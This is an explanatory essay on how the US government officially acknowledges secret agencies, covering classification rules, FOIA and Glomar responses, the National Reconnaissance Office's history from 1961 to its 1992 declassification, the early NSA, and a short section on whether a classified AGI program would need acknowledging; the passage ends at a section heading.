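# Official acknowledgment that secret agencies exist: the NRO, the NSA, Glomar responses and the question of a classified AGI program

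## What it means for a government to acknowledge a secret body

Most secret agencies are secret only in what they do. The Central Intelligence Agency (CIA), for example, hides its operations but has a website and a publicly named director. For a few agencies, the government has treated their existence as an official secret too, so that officials could not name them in open documents. The National Reconnaissance Office (NRO), which builds and runs American spy satellites, had that status from 1961 until the Pentagon announced its existence in September 1992.

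Official acknowledgment moves a body from the second condition to the first. It is a statement, by an authority entitled to speak for the government, that a body, program or record exists. Such a statement discloses what American officials call the "fact of", the bare fact that something exists, which they can classify or declassify separately from every detail about it. The phrase appears throughout the internal papers on the NRO that Richelson collected in *Out of the Black* (2008).

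### How the United States classifies information

The American rules come mostly from presidents. Franklin Roosevelt issued the first presidential order on classification in March 1940, relying on a 1938 statute about military installations. According to the Congressional Research Service's *Security Classification Policy and Procedure*, nothing in that statute's history suggests that Congress expected it to lead to a classification system. A 1951 order extended the power to classify to non-military agencies. The current order is Executive Order 13526, which Barack Obama signed in December 2009. The Information Security Oversight Office (ISOO), which supervises the system, still treats that order as the governing text in *Reforming the "Court of Last Resort" for Declassification Decisions* (2026).

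The order, published in full on the Obama White House's *21st Century Government* page, sets four conditions for classifying information. An official with "original classification authority" must make the decision. The government must own, produce or control the information. The information must fall into one of eight categories, which include military plans, intelligence activities, cryptology, and scientific or technological matters related to national security. Last, the official must judge that unauthorized disclosure could reasonably be expected to damage national security, and be able to identify or describe the damage. The severity of the expected damage determines the classification level: Confidential for damage, Secret for serious damage, and Top Secret for exceptionally grave damage.

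The existence of an agency is not one of the eight categories of classifiable information. An official who wants to classify the fact that a body exists must fit it under another category, most naturally intelligence activities, and then describe the harm that would follow if an outsider learned only that fact. Whether that disclosure would cause harm is a narrower question than whether the body's work needs protection, but the two are easy to confuse.

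The President, the Vice President, agency heads and other officials whom the President designates may classify information, and they may delegate that power to subordinates in writing. People without that authority still apply markings, because anyone who copies or summarizes classified material has to carry over its markings. Under the order, officials may not classify information to conceal lawbreaking, inefficiency or error, or to spare a person or agency embarrassment, and they should not classify it if they have significant doubt about the need to.

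The official who classified information can declassify it, as can that official's successor or supervisor, or someone the agency has authorized in writing. The Director of National Intelligence may declassify intelligence information after consulting the agency it came from. The Congressional Research Service's *Procedures for Declassifying Intelligence of Public Interest* (2025) describes two other routes. The President can declassify executive branch documents under constitutional authority, and Congress can disclose secrets under its own rules. If the Senate intelligence committee votes to disclose a secret, the President has five days to object in writing. If he does, the full Senate considers the matter in closed session. The House has a similar procedure.

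Officials who hold these broad powers do not always use them in an orderly way. Lim (2026), in *Trump says he directed Pulte to 'declassify whatever you want'*, reported the president's account of an instruction to the acting intelligence director, Bill Pulte. Such an instruction gives an official discretion over what to declassify, but it does not by itself change the status of any particular fact.

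Members of the public can also push for disclosure, though weakly. A citizen may ask an agency to review a specific document for declassification and may finally appeal to an interagency panel whose rulings only the President can overturn. In August 2026, ISOO counted more than 1,200 appeals waiting before that panel, over half of them because an agency had missed its deadlines. The request also has to describe the document well enough for the agency to find it, which will be hard for someone who has never heard of the agency.

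### The Freedom of Information Act

The Freedom of Information Act (FOIA) lets anyone request records from a federal agency. The agency must release them unless it reasonably foresees harm to an interest that one of nine exemptions protects, such as national security, personal privacy or law enforcement. Exemption 1 covers properly classified information. Exemption 3 covers information protected by other statutes, such as the National Security Act of 1947, which shields intelligence sources and methods. If the agency refuses a request, the requester can sue.

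When an agency answers a FOIA request, it usually confirms that the records exist, even if it releases none of them. *NCND/Glomar* (2024), a guide from the Office of Government Information Services, the federal FOIA ombudsman, explains that the agency does this by searching for the records, blacking out what it wants to protect and citing an exemption. The D.C. Circuit (2025), the appeals court that hears many of these cases, restated the usual rule that an agency must admit to having records before it withholds them. The exception is the Glomar response, in which an agency neither confirms nor denies that the records exist.

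Judges rarely second-guess an agency's prediction of damage. *Exemption 1*, a chapter of the Department of Justice's FOIA guide, collects decisions in which courts asked only whether the agency's explanation was "logical and plausible". Courts defer because they think intelligence officials know more than they do about the likely harm, which is often true. As a result, the executive branch largely decides for itself whether disclosure would cause damage. FOIA also doesn't guarantee access to everything that officials leave unclassified. *Pentagon proposes new secrecy power to withhold unclassified records from public-access laws*, a CBS News article, describes a bill that would let the defense secretary withhold "controlled unclassified information" as well.

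### Acknowledgments, leaks and open secrets

An acknowledgment differs from a leak because it comes from someone with the authority to disclose the information. Under Executive Order 13526, leaked information stays classified even if the document containing it is genuine. The Department of Justice's *Waiver & Discretionary Disclosure*, a chapter of its FOIA guide, describes an official disclosure as one in which an authoritative government official allowed the specific information to become public. Judges have refused to give leaks the same effect, partly because an agency would then have to confirm a secret whenever someone leaked it.

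Press reports do not amount to official acknowledgment. In *Alfred A. Knopf, Inc. v. William Colby* (1975), a publisher's suit against the director of central intelligence, the Fourth Circuit distinguished a reporter who guesses at a secret, or attributes it to unnamed sources, from a person "in a position to know of it officially". A foreign intelligence service has to decide how much of a newspaper story to believe until an official statement confirms it.

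Courts have held that people who have left government can no longer speak for it, so a former official's memoir does not count as official acknowledgment, even if the author learned the facts in office. One example is *Wilson v. McConnell*, a 2007 decision of a federal court in New York. A newspaper column had exposed Valerie Wilson as a CIA officer in 2003, and investigators traced the leak to senior government officials. She resigned and wrote a memoir, but the CIA would not let her print the dates of her employment. The court sided with the government, and the dates remained secret even though the news had widely reported that she had worked for the agency.

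Off-the-record confirmation is the least settled of these. For some years after a 1973 newspaper article on the NRO, the Pentagon's press office would confirm to reporters who asked that the NRO existed. Richelson notes that the government did not regard this as declassification. But in 1989 a federal court held that an agency could not use Exemption 1 to protect what its official had told the press off the record, and the Department of Justice lists the case among its examples of waiver. The government's position is stronger if acknowledgment means a deliberate public act, but looks weaker if it only requires someone with authority to have removed the doubt.

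A current official's public statement may not count as official acknowledgment. Courts do not treat disclosures by members of Congress as official agency disclosures, and they generally do not treat one agency's statement as an admission by another. In 2020, the Second Circuit, an appeals court in New York, declined to treat even a president's public remarks about an alleged covert program as declassification, because the remarks were too vague to establish what he meant and the CIA had sworn that no declassification procedure had followed.

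A fact can therefore be an open secret, widely known or reported while the government still officially treats it as secret. Books and articles had placed NRO ground stations at Pine Gap in Australia, Menwith Hill in England and other sites years before the NRO acknowledged them in 2008, as Richelson recounts in *Lifting the Veil on NRO Satellite Systems and Ground Stations* (2012). The NRO's satellite launches were also open secrets. Amateur observers could often work out the orbits, and with the launch site and the "classified" label they could tell whose satellite had gone up. In 1996 officials decided to acknowledge future launches, on the grounds that the secrecy served no purpose, cost money and weakened the classification system. The last reason has some weight, since people who guard a secret that everyone knows may come to take other secrets less seriously.

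### Classified, covert and clandestine

"Classified" describes the legal status of information, while "covert" and "clandestine" describe how someone carries out an activity. Outsiders may see a covert act but not who sponsors it, whereas a clandestine act is itself hidden.

The CIA's attempt to raise a sunken Soviet submarine was covert, clandestine and classified. The submarine sank in the Pacific in March 1968, and the agency arranged for the billionaire Howard Hughes to announce that his company was building a ship, the *Hughes Glomar Explorer*, to collect minerals from the ocean floor. The voyage was covert because the ship was in plain view when the salvage began in June 1974 but its sponsor was hidden. The lifting of the submarine was clandestine because it took place out of sight, far below the surface. The project's records were classified and remained so after the press broke the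 story in February 1975.

The same distinction applies to organizations. A front company is a covert body. It has a name, an office and perhaps customers, but its government backing is hidden. A body whose existence is classified may have no public presence at all. Officials use the terms more loosely. In 1992, the NRO's planners described their task as moving from a "covert" to an "overt" organization, though they needed to declassify its existence.

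### What a government can acknowledge, item by item

Acknowledgment is usually partial. A government can separately disclose a body's existence, name, mission, leadership, location, budget and activities, and the statute or directive that gives it its powers. The CIA, whose existence nobody disputes, still tells FOIA requesters that it will neither confirm nor deny having records on ten subjects. According to the Office of Government Information Services, these include its budget and spending, and the names, titles and salaries of its personnel.

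Two invented agencies illustrate the separation. The first is a Harbor Survey Office, which publishes charts of foreign ports but secretly taps undersea cables. The second is a bureau that reads foreign diplomats' messages. The government says openly that it reads such messages but has never said that any particular bureau does so.

| Item | Harbor Survey Office | Message-reading bureau |
|---|---|---|
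| Existence | Admitted | Secret |
| Name | Admitted | Secret |
| Mission | False: charting ports | Function admitted, without saying who performs it |
| Legal basis | Public mapping statute; secret directive for the cables | Secret directive |
| Leaders | Named | Secret |
| Location | Admitted | Secret |
| Budget | Published as mapping | Hidden in another department's total |
| Activities | Charts public, cable taps secret | Secret |

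The government has admitted that the Harbor Survey Office exists but has left the public with a false belief about what it does. A citizen who writes to its director will get a helpful letter about tides. This is arguably worse than silence, since the citizen now thinks there is nothing to ask. In the bureau's case, the public knows about the activity but not the body that carries it out. Legislators can debate whether their country should read ambassadors' mail, and can even vote to forbid it, but they have no named official to summon.

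Both patterns have real counterparts. President Jimmy Carter acknowledged in October 1978 that the United States photographed other countries from space, but the government kept the NRO, which ran the satellites, officially secret for almost fourteen more years. Officials came close to giving a false description in 1972, when they wanted to share data from secret military weather satellites with civilian scientists. The director of the NRO proposed calling the next satellite in the series the first operational one and, if anyone asked, passing off its predecessors as research and development. Air Force officers questioned the cover story. In a reply that Richelson prints, the director agreed to say only that the data came from a classified military space program, which was true but left out a good deal.

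### The question for a secret AGI program

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is AI that matches or exceeds people at nearly all cognitive work. A state might try to build it in secret, in its own laboratories or by directing a company's. In the United States, officials could try to place such a program in the category of scientific and technological matters relating to national security, and they might classify its existence as well as its methods. The damage test would then apply to both, so officials would have to consider what harm would follow if an adversary learned how the system worked, and what harm would follow if it learned only that the program existed.

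Whether a government should admit to a classified AGI program depends in part on a more general question that older secret agencies have already raised: must a government at least admit that a secret body exists before the public can hold it to account? Accountability requires an actor to explain its conduct to a forum that can question it, judge it and impose consequences. It is hard to see how the public could be that forum for a body whose existence it does not suspect, which some writers call a deep secret. The case of the message-reading bureau gives some reason to doubt that admission is necessary, because people there can argue about a function without knowing who performs it. The Harbor Survey Office raises a different worry, that a government could admit a body exists and still give the public almost nothing it could use.

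## An agency whose existence was classified: the National Reconnaissance Office, 1961 to 1992

The United States did not at first hide that it was building spy satellites. In 1960 the Air Force was developing one family of them, called SAMOS. President Dwight Eisenhower had directed that the program stay unclassified, though its operations and pictures would be secret. That August the Air Force set up an Office of Missile and Satellite Systems to manage SAMOS, and the trade magazine *Aviation Week* reported the change as ordinary news. Richelson found the office in the Pentagon's unclassified telephone directory for April 1961, with a subheading for "Satellite Reconnaissance". Five months later the government put the Air Force's and the CIA's reconnaissance satellites under a new body, the NRO, whose name officials could not print in an unclassified document.

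### From the telephone directory to Top Secret

The CIA was running a separate satellite project, CORONA, which was covert from the start. It launched the satellites under cover of a supposed scientific series called DISCOVERER. The first successful mission lasted one day in August 1960 and brought back more pictures of the Soviet Union than four years of U-2 spy plane flights (Richelson, 2007, *Secrecy and U.S. Satellite Reconnaissance, 1958-1976*).

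Officials worried about publicity because of the U-2. Soviet forces had shot one down on May 1, 1960, and captured its pilot, Francis Gary Powers, and Eisenhower had to stop the flights. That August, intelligence analysts concluded that Soviet leaders would have to react if Washington acknowledged its reconnaissance satellites. The thinking seems to have been that Moscow could overlook the satellites while it merely suspected them, but not easily once the United States publicly said they were overhead.

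Richard Leghorn, who headed the company that built CORONA's camera, had argued against this secrecy in April 1959. He said it made the satellites more vulnerable because it led people to think of them as espionage, the "worst possible" context for defending them politically. He thought that if the government treated photography from space as a normal activity, other countries might come to accept it as one.

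John F. Kennedy chose secrecy. Six days after he took office, the Pentagon's head of public affairs wrote to him about a "severe reduction" in what the press would learn about SAMOS. In March 1962 the Pentagon classified the details of all military space programs, reasoning that protecting only some of them would show outsiders which ones mattered.

Two presidential advisers, James Killian and Edwin Land, wanted the CIA and the Air Force to coordinate their satellite work, and a dispute between the agencies over a planned launch in 1961 helped persuade Defense Secretary Robert McNamara that they were right. On September 6, 1961, his deputy, Roswell Gilpatric, wrote to CIA director Allen Dulles to confirm their agreement to create the NRO. The office would run, under a single security system, the National Reconnaissance Program, which combined the two agencies' satellites and spy flights.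 The Navy's satellites, which picked up radar signals, joined the program in the spring of 1962.

According to a memo of June 14, 1963, apparently from the CIA's security office, the title "NRO" was classified SECRET and the existence of the National Reconnaissance Program was classified TOP SECRET. The memo also explained how to refer to the office's leaders and staff in unclassified papers without using the classified terms. This was possible because they had other, public jobs. Joseph Charyk, who became the office's sole director in 1962, was publicly the Under Secretary of the Air Force, and John McLucas, a later director, held the same two posts in 1972. The public could look up these men and their salaries without learning that they spent much of their time running the NRO.

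The secrecy also caused problems inside the government. In January 1962 the senior Pentagon representative at the center that interpreted satellite photographs complained that he could not tell other organizations about a new CORONA camera. The Strategic Air Command and others that would have to interpret its pictures therefore could not prepare. He wrote that national security had "already suffered materially" for the sake of a questionable rule.

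### How the name got out

The office remained almost entirely secret for nearly ten years. Specialists and reporters knew that the United States flew reconnaissance satellites, but the press did not name the organization behind them until January 22, 1971, when the *New York Times* mentioned it in an article on intelligence and foreign policy. The mention was so brief that nobody followed it up. An internal review, reproduced in the National Reconnaissance Office's *USIB Meeting on NRO Security Posture* (1974), counted about seven public references between then and mid-1973. Officials ignored them all, and the reviewers thought the lack of further questions might show that this was the right response.

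Congress accidentally disclosed the name on October 12, 1973, when a special committee on secret government documents named the NRO in its report, unaware that the name was classified. On December 9 the *Washington Post* published the first long article on the office, under the headline "A $1.5 Billion Secret in Sky".

The National Reconnaissance Office's staff later reconstructed what followed in a chronology attached to *Protection of NRO Identity* (1977). The day after the article, the staff proposed that the Pentagon tell callers only that it did not discuss reconnaissance. Defense Secretary James Schlesinger and the director of central intelligence, William Colby, chose a franker reply, for use only if someone asked: "Yes, there is an NRO." The spokesman could add that a senior Air Force civilian ran it and that all other details were classified. In February 1974 an Associated Press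 reporter asked privately and got this answer, but the AP ran no story. In April 1975 the CBS program *60 Minutes* asked whether the office was in the Air Force, what its staff size and budget were, and whether any of its people would talk, even in confidence. The Pentagon replied that there was an NRO and that all details were classified.

The government was inconsistent about acknowledging the NRO. In February 1974 the CIA withdrew its objection to naming the NRO in *The CIA and the Cult of Intelligence*, the book behind the *Knopf v. Colby* lawsuit. That month the NRO shelved a press release that would have acknowledged its existence. People who filed FOIA requests for details in 1975 and 1976 learned only that the Pentagon "does not discuss" reconnaissance activities. A reporter could therefore get confirmation by telephone when a FOIA requester could not. In August 1976 NRO staff reviewed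 the classification of the two names and decided to keep it.

Officials disagreed about the leak's legal effect. The 1974 reviewers thought the congressional report amounted to official acknowledgment and recommended declassifying the name. In 1977 the staff still considered the name secret, even though outsiders knew it. Courts have since tended to side with the staff on disclosures by Congress, but the "Yes, there is an NRO" answer came from the Pentagon itself.

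### Admitting the satellites before the office

While reporters were finding the NRO's name, officials were arguing about whether to admit a different secret, the "fact of" satellite reconnaissance. The pressure to admit it came from arms control. In May 1972 President Richard Nixon signed the first strategic arms agreements with the Soviet Union, known as SALT I, which limited each side's missiles. The administration had to convince Congress that it would detect Soviet cheating, and it relied on satellites to do that. According to an article in The Space Review, there was little early doubt on the American side that satellites could do this job, although the people who built them worried that others overestimated the satellites' abilities.

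Defense Secretary Melvin Laird wrote to Henry Kissinger, Nixon's national security adviser, on June 8, 1972, recommending disclosure. He argued that the fact was already "widely known" and that admitting it would make the government's assurances about verification credible. The State Department, the CIA and the Arms Control and Disarmament Agency supported him, according to *White House Decision Not to Disclose "Fact Of"* (1972), a day-by-day reconstruction by the National Reconnaissance Office's staff. Nixon's science adviser strongly opposed disclosure, as did two officials in Laird's own department. Kissinger's aides also advised against it, and he agreed. On June 17 his deputy, Alexander Haig, told the agencies that the government would not reveal what types of system it used for verification.

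By then officials had disagreed over the letter that would send the agreements to Congress. A draft illustrated the ban on interfering with verification by stating that the Soviets would not use anti-satellite weapons against American satellites in orbit. The Joint Chiefs of Staff had the sentence removed, but the White House later decided to restore it. When the Joint Chiefs asked whether it revealed the secret, Kissinger's staff replied that they should read the reference to satellites as hypothetical. The NRO's staff did not know why Kissinger had refused disclosure, but supposed that he saw little benefit for ratification and too much uncertainty about how the Soviets and other countries would respond. They described the outcome as "unexpected but not unwelcomed".

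The question came up again in 1974, 1976 and 1977, with the same result each time. Colby argued in 1974 that the existing policy forced officials to break the security rules or seem evasive when Congress or the press asked how they would verify a treaty. His successor, George H. W. Bush, asked President Gerald Ford in June 1976 to declassify the fact without announcing it, and to acknowledge it only when necessary.

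Jimmy Carter faced the same problem as Nixon with a second treaty, SALT II. *Declassifying the "Fact of" Satellite Reconnaissance* (Richelson, 2007) describes how his administration handled it. In May 1978, the administration lowered the classification of the fact that the United States conducted satellite reconnaissance from Secret to Confidential. In August, Secretary of State Cyrus Vance and the arms control director, Paul Warnke, argued for full disclosure. Vance's deputy, Warren Christopher, explained in September that they wanted to reach members of the public who "want SALT but worry about Soviet cheating". A White House committee reached a consensus for disclosure on September 20, and Carter approved it the next day.

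Stansfield Turner, the director of central intelligence, objected that an announcement might hurt the upcoming prosecution of William Kampiles, a former CIA employee who had sold the Soviets the manual for a reconnaissance satellite. The Justice Department disagreed. Turner also advised Carter not to draw attention to the change of policy if he did mention the satellites. Officials planned how to notify the Soviet Union and the allies, and wrote approved answers to 31 questions that reporters might ask. Carter acknowledged the satellites on October 1, 1978, in a speech at the Kennedy Space Center that was mostly about American activities in space.

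The reaction was mild. The State Department reported two weeks later that some of the consequences officials had feared had not materialized. A member of the National Security Council staff called the response "very good", given what opponents had forecast. But as intelligence officials had predicted, the disclosure had not eased public worries about SALT, according to a November memo to Turner. Six weeks was a short time to judge that, and some officials had argued earlier that the admission would persuade people only if the government released photographs with it, which Carter did not do. Still, the evidence suggests that both sides had exaggerated the importance of officially acknowledging what interested people already knew.

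Carter's admission covered only photographic satellites. The existence of other satellites, which intercepted foreign communications, radar and missile signals, stayed secret, as did the NRO itself. The NRO's director, Hans Mark, was willing to see the photographic satellites acknowledged but suggested raising the classification of the interception satellites.

### The arguments over admission

The fullest record of the officials' reasoning is the 1974 review, which NRO and CIA representatives carried out at Colby's request. They considered seven possible levels of disclosure and recorded arguments for and against. Some of those arguments follow.

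| Level of disclosure | For | Against |
|---|---|---|
| Keep the old secrecy | Silence discourages questions; the rule is easy to follow | Guarding "non-secrets" makes real secrets look less important |
| Name and initials | Stops outsiders mocking the policy; allows normal budgeting | Tacitly admits reconnaissance; alerts all of Congress |
| "Fact of" satellite reconnaissance | Makes other secrecy more credible; eases use of the photographs | Complaints at the United Nations; possible loss of foreign bases |
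| Director and deputy | Gives the press and other agencies someone to contact | Points to the CIA's role; exposes the director to lobbying |
| Staff organization, participating agencies, budget, personnel | Shows Congress and the public how the money is spent | Shows adversaries too; invites audits and investigations |
| Program offices and contractors | May attract more competitors for contracts | A contractor's name can reveal the work, as Eastman Kodak would suggest photography |
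| Remove extra access controls but keep everything classified | Simplifies security | Raises the chance of a leak |

Officials objected most often that one disclosure would lead to another. McLucas, the director in the early 1970s, raised the idea of declassifying the office with Richard Helms, then director of central intelligence, and recalled years later that Helms feared a "slippery slope" from a harmless disclosure to damaging ones. The 1977 memo argued this in more detail. If people without special clearances could use the initials "NRO", they would attach them to particular officials and offices, and readers would scribble notes in margins to explain the letters. The initials would attract unusual attention, protection would erode, and Soviet intelligence would have an easier target. The 1974 reviewers worried about public curiosity. Except for "nefarious groups such as the Mafia",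 they could think of no organization whose name and leaders were known but whose structure was not.

The staff's own chronology counts against this slippery-slope argument, although the argument is plausible, because an admitted fact gives a reporter the next question to ask. By 1977, the Pentagon had been ready for more than three years to confirm the office's existence to anyone who asked. The *Congressional Quarterly* made numerous inquiries and, according to the staff, dropped the story because it could find no information. CBS broadcast that there was an NRO in the Pentagon, without further details. Officials had admitted one fact and kept the others secret, which the argument predicted they could not do. After Carter's speech, the government also kept its signals satellites officially secret for well over a decade. It released much more after 1992, beginning with CORONA's photographs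 in 1995, but through a series of deliberate decisions about old programs.

At a meeting of the intelligence agencies on July 11, 1974, Admiral de Poix, speaking for the Defense Intelligence Agency and the armed services, suggested that admitting the photographic satellites existed could act as a "lightning rod", drawing the press and Congress away from more sensitive work. Lieutenant General Lew Allen disagreed. He directed the National Security Agency (NSA), which intercepts foreign communications and whose name, unlike the NRO's, was public. He feared that an admission about photographs would lead straight to questions about signals satellites. The NRO official who took notes thought Allen made the most eloquent case against release. The FBI's representative adopted Allen's arguments, and the Treasury's said he favored disclosure but found the objections impressive.

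The expected foreign reaction had changed a good deal since 1961. By 1974 the Soviet Union had its own reconnaissance satellites, and the two governments had at least tacitly agreed not to interfere with each other's. The reviewers now worried more about countries without satellites. Brazil had proposed a treaty at the United Nations to regulate observation from space, and the reviewers feared that an open admission would help such efforts or lead friendly governments to withdraw permission for American bases. They argued that no nation was yet "accosted" by being photographed, so none had to protest. This seems to me the best reason anyone gave for keeping an open secret, since a government may be able to tolerate something as long as nobody makes it respond in public. But the reviewers were also making a prediction that officials could check, and the response to Carter's speech did not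 bear it out.

The main argument for disclosure was that keeping widely known facts secret damaged the rest of the secrecy system. A State Department representative warned as early as 1966 that excessive protection of the "fact of" was "prejudicial to the integrity of the system". The 1974 reviewers wrote that this concern ran through all their discussions. Some arguments for secrecy were weak. In 1961 a CIA security official opposed showing the Soviets a CORONA photograph because it would do "grievous damage", but Richelson points out that his only evidence was how hard the government had worked to keep the program secret.

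The review also bears on accountability, because it listed more scrutiny among the drawbacks of disclosure. It predicted that acknowledging just the office's name would alert the "total Congress" to work that committee chairmen then kept to themselves and a few colleagues. Naming the director would expose him to "the usual Congressional inquiries", including pressure to buy from companies in members' home states. Further disclosure would bring audits, investigations and inspections. The reviewers valued the office's short chains of approval, and agreed that looser security should not become a reason for "regularizing" it. The review shows that people inside the office thought secrecy spared them some oversight. It does not prove that acknowledgment would have made oversight effective, because the reviewers were predicting and had an interest in the existing arrangement.

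### Turner's finding and the return to silence

Most of these arguments were about whether the benefits of disclosure outweighed the risks, but Turner's staff questioned whether the government was entitled to classify the names at all. In 1979 Turner was planning to simplify the special controls on intelligence above Top Secret, and memos on the plan stated that the names of the office and its program "fail to meet the test of classification". On this view, officials had to identify some harm from disclosure to keep the names classified, whether or not disclosure would be useful.

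Turner discussed the idea with Defense Secretary Harold Brown that October and then tried to get the intelligence agencies to study it. A security official reported in November that the NRO was supposedly helping "but in truth is just stalling and doing nothing". Carter left office before Turner could carry out the plan, and the Reagan administration did not take it up.

An outside attempt to reopen the question of declassification may have made the NRO more secret. In April 1980 Abraham Wagner, who ran a small research firm in California, gave the office a "devil's advocate" paper that set out four options for declassification. It reached the deputy director, Donald Haas, in July. The official who passed it on was unpersuaded, and expected Haas and a colleague to see it mainly as a way to block declassification. Haas apparently circled a sentence on the first page, which stated that the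 Pentagon's press office would confirm the NRO's existence if asked. Afterwards the press office stopped confirming it. Richelson infers the connection from the circled sentence and the timing, which are suggestive but not conclusive.

The silence lasted twelve years. In March 1981 the *New York Times* reported that the Reagan administration was considering acknowledging the NRO, and a Pentagon staff officer warned that the article might be "baiting" the government into releasing information. Ten years later Turner, by then a private citizen, wrote about intelligence reform in *Foreign Affairs*. Although he had run American intelligence for four years and concluded that the NRO's name was not properly secret, he had to call it the "Satellite Reconnaissance Agency" because the real name was classified "for reasons that are difficult to comprehend".

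### The decision of 1992

By 1992 the Soviet Union was gone. Far more of the government, including military commanders in the field, used what the satellites collected, and it was awkward to work with an organization they could not name. The NRO was also replacing the separate Air Force, CIA and Navy programs that had made it up since 1962 with directorates based on the type of satellite. It was moving towards a single headquarters, whose cost would set off a dispute with senators in 1994. Robert Gates, the director of central intelligence, was making modest moves towards openness as well. The Federation of American Scientists' *Cover Stories* describes a rule he approved in April 1992 that created a presumption in favor of releasing the CIA's historical records.

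In March Gates asked a panel led by Robert Fuhrman, a former head of the aerospace company Lockheed, to examine the NRO's future, and it reported in April. According to Richelson (2000), the panel's members called the office's existence an "open secret". They argued that trying to keep such secrets "weakens the case for preserving 'real' secrets" and that the secrecy made it harder for the office to deal with the people who used its products. They recommended declassifying its existence, its mission, its senior officials and the location of its headquarters.

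The office's board of directors issued guidance on the change on May 1. Its staff spent the rest of the month on practical questions, such as how much of the NRO's structure to reveal, how to handle FOIA requests, and how to keep what they saw as its good features. The office's security staff appear to have wanted it to stay covert, and they proposed an alternative. Officials also asked Richard Curl, who advised the State Department on intelligence technology, about foreign reactions, and he recommended a low-key approach.

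Martin Faga, the NRO's director, sent his recommendations to Gates and Defense Secretary Richard Cheney on July 30. He reported that the Senate intelligence committee favored declassification and that it would be difficult for the president to certify that disclosure would cause "grave damage to the nation". Faga thought the names did not meet the standard for classification, as Turner's staff had concluded in 1979. An attachment predicted no significant foreign reaction, because other countries had largely accepted satellite reconnaissance and the announcement would tell them little new.

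Faga met Cheney and Gates on September 2, and Gates wrote to Cheney the next day recommending release. Lawyers then formalized the decision. Gates listed the facts to be released in the Director of Central Intelligence's *Declassification of Specified Information Relating to the National Reconnaissance Office* (1992), dated September 15, and stated that, in his judgment, disclosing them would not damage national security. The acting secretary of defense declassified them on September 17. President George H. W. Bush, who had asked Ford to declassify the satellites sixteen years earlier, also approved. On September 18, Deputy Secretary of Defense Donald Atwood announced that the NRO existed.

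Officials recorded mostly administrative reasons for acknowledging the NRO. They wanted to work more easily with the rest of the government, support the military, protect the credibility of other secrets and satisfy the Senate committee. The committee may have pressed for acknowledgment because it wanted more public accountability, but that was not a prominent reason in the executive branch's own papers.

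### What the announcement disclosed

The Department of Defense's *Memorandum for Correspondents* (1992) is one page long and follows Gates's list almost word for word. It ends the satellite agency's secrecy, but it refers to "spaceborne" systems and never uses the word "satellite".

| Item | Disclosed on September 18, 1992 | Held back |
|---|---|---|
| Existence and name | The NRO and the National Reconnaissance Program | Most of the office's history |
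| Mission | Developing, buying and operating spaceborne and airborne systems that collect intelligence | Whether it intercepted signals from space; names and abilities of its satellites |
| Control | Shared roles of the defense secretary and the director of central intelligence | Internal structure |
| Leaders | Faga, his deputy Jimmie Hill, and Rear Admiral Daniel March, deputy for military support | Heads of the directorates |
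| Location | An address at the Pentagon and a telephone number | Other offices and ground stations |
| Budget | That the National Reconnaissance Program funded the office | The amount |
| Staff | Nothing beyond the three leaders | Numbers, names and affiliation |

The memorandum states that "no other information" about the office was declassified. Faga had wanted to disclose somewhat more, but Cheney and Gates turned down some of his recommendations, mainly those on signals satellites. The government did not acknowledge collecting signals from space until the mid-1990s. Officials had also considered releasing the office's organizational structure and the names of its directorate chiefs but decided against it.

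The people who worked there noticed little change at first. On the day of the announcement, Faga told employees that their connection with the NRO remained classified, under the same special controls that protected other sensitive intelligence. They could now say that the NRO existed, but could acknowledge a connection only with their parent organization, such as the Air Force or the Navy. Earlier guidance had told them which entrances to use to avoid the press. The State Department sent the text of the announcement to every American diplomatic post and told staff to use only that text to answer questions.

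### Keeping the files out of reach

Acknowledgment made it easier to ask for the office's records. Before 1992 a FOIA requester might not know the NRO existed, or might get the Pentagon's stock reply about reconnaissance. Afterwards anyone could write to a named agency at a published address. Faga's staff foresaw this, and the July papers stated that legislation exempting all of the office's operational files from FOIA searches was "required".

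The Pentagon's general counsel, David Addington, prepared a letter to the Speaker of the House explaining a proposed National Reconnaissance Office Security Act. The bill would have exempted the NRO from legal requirements, including those under FOIA, to disclose information about its organization and functions or its files on foreign intelligence collection. The government could then have acknowledged the office and, almost simultaneously, exempted much of it from the main law through which the public could learn more.

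Nobody introduced the bill, but the office later obtained much of what it had sought. Congress exempted its operational files from FOIA, so the office generally does not have to search them when it receives a request. A separate statute, section 424 of title 10 of the US Code, allows it to withhold information about its organization and functions, as well as the names of its staff.

FOIA still applies to some of the office's records. When John Greenewald, who runs an online archive of government documents, asked for the office's guide to declassifying 25-year-old information, the National Reconnaissance Office (2013) replied that it had found 272 pages.

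## An agency named in law but not explained: the National Security Agency, 1952 to 1975

NRO officials sought legal protection for the office's files after deciding to admit that the office existed. The National Security Agency (NSA), which intercepts foreign communications and protects American ones, got that kind of protection in 1959 from a public law that named the agency in its title.

The government had acknowledged the National Security Agency by 1959, though for the agency's first few years its existence was nearly as secret as the NRO's. People in Washington used to joke that the initials stood for "No Such Agency", and some accounts take the joke literally, dating the first acknowledgment to a Senate hearing on October 29, 1975.

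### Truman's memorandum

After the Second World War the armed services each had their own units for intercepting and decoding foreign messages, and in 1949 the Defense Department set up an Armed Forces Security Agency to direct them. In practice the agency had little power, because it was supposed to do only what the services' units did not (Richelson 2000, *The National Security Agency Declassified*). Walter Bedell Smith, the director of central intelligence, wrote in December 1951 that control of the work "had proved ineffective". A committee recommended stronger national direction in June 1952. President Harry Truman and his National Security Council adopted most of its advice that October, according to the State Department's *Editorial Note* on these events.

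Truman gave the order in a seven-page memorandum to the secretaries of state and defense, dated October 24, 1952 and classified Top Secret. A copy survives among Henry Kissinger's papers, in the National Security Council file *ICRC Classification Review of 1952 Truman Memorandum on Communications Intelligence Activities* (1975). Truman called the interception of foreign communications "a national responsibility" and put all the government's resources for it under the control of NSA's director. The director would be a career officer of at least three-star rank.

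Truman's memorandum also set out who would control the director. The secretaries of state and defense would set policy together. A board of nine members, drawn from the armed services, the CIA, the FBI and other departments, would vote on disputed matters, with two votes each for the State Department and the CIA. A member who lost could appeal to the two secretaries, and in an emergency to the president. The director was therefore accountable to people who could overrule him, but everyone involved worked for the president, and the memorandum gave no role to Congress or the courts.

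Its last paragraph exempted communications intelligence from executive branch orders about intelligence or classified material unless an order expressly included it. An official drafting a general rule for the intelligence agencies therefore had to know about this exception to bring NSA under the rule.

The agency opened on November 4, 1952. James Bamford, whose book *The Puzzle Palace* (1982) was the first comprehensive account of it, wrote that there was no press announcement or congressional debate, and that only a handful of people in the government could know it existed. *FOIA Jewel* (CJS, 1990), a message to an internet mailing list, quotes the passage at length. Bamford may have exaggerated how few people knew, because the agency was already large. NSA's *60 Years of Defending Our Nation* (2012) puts its staff that year at about 7,600, and Bamford put it at 10,000. Still, nobody seems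 to have found a public mention of the agency from its first months.

### How the name became public

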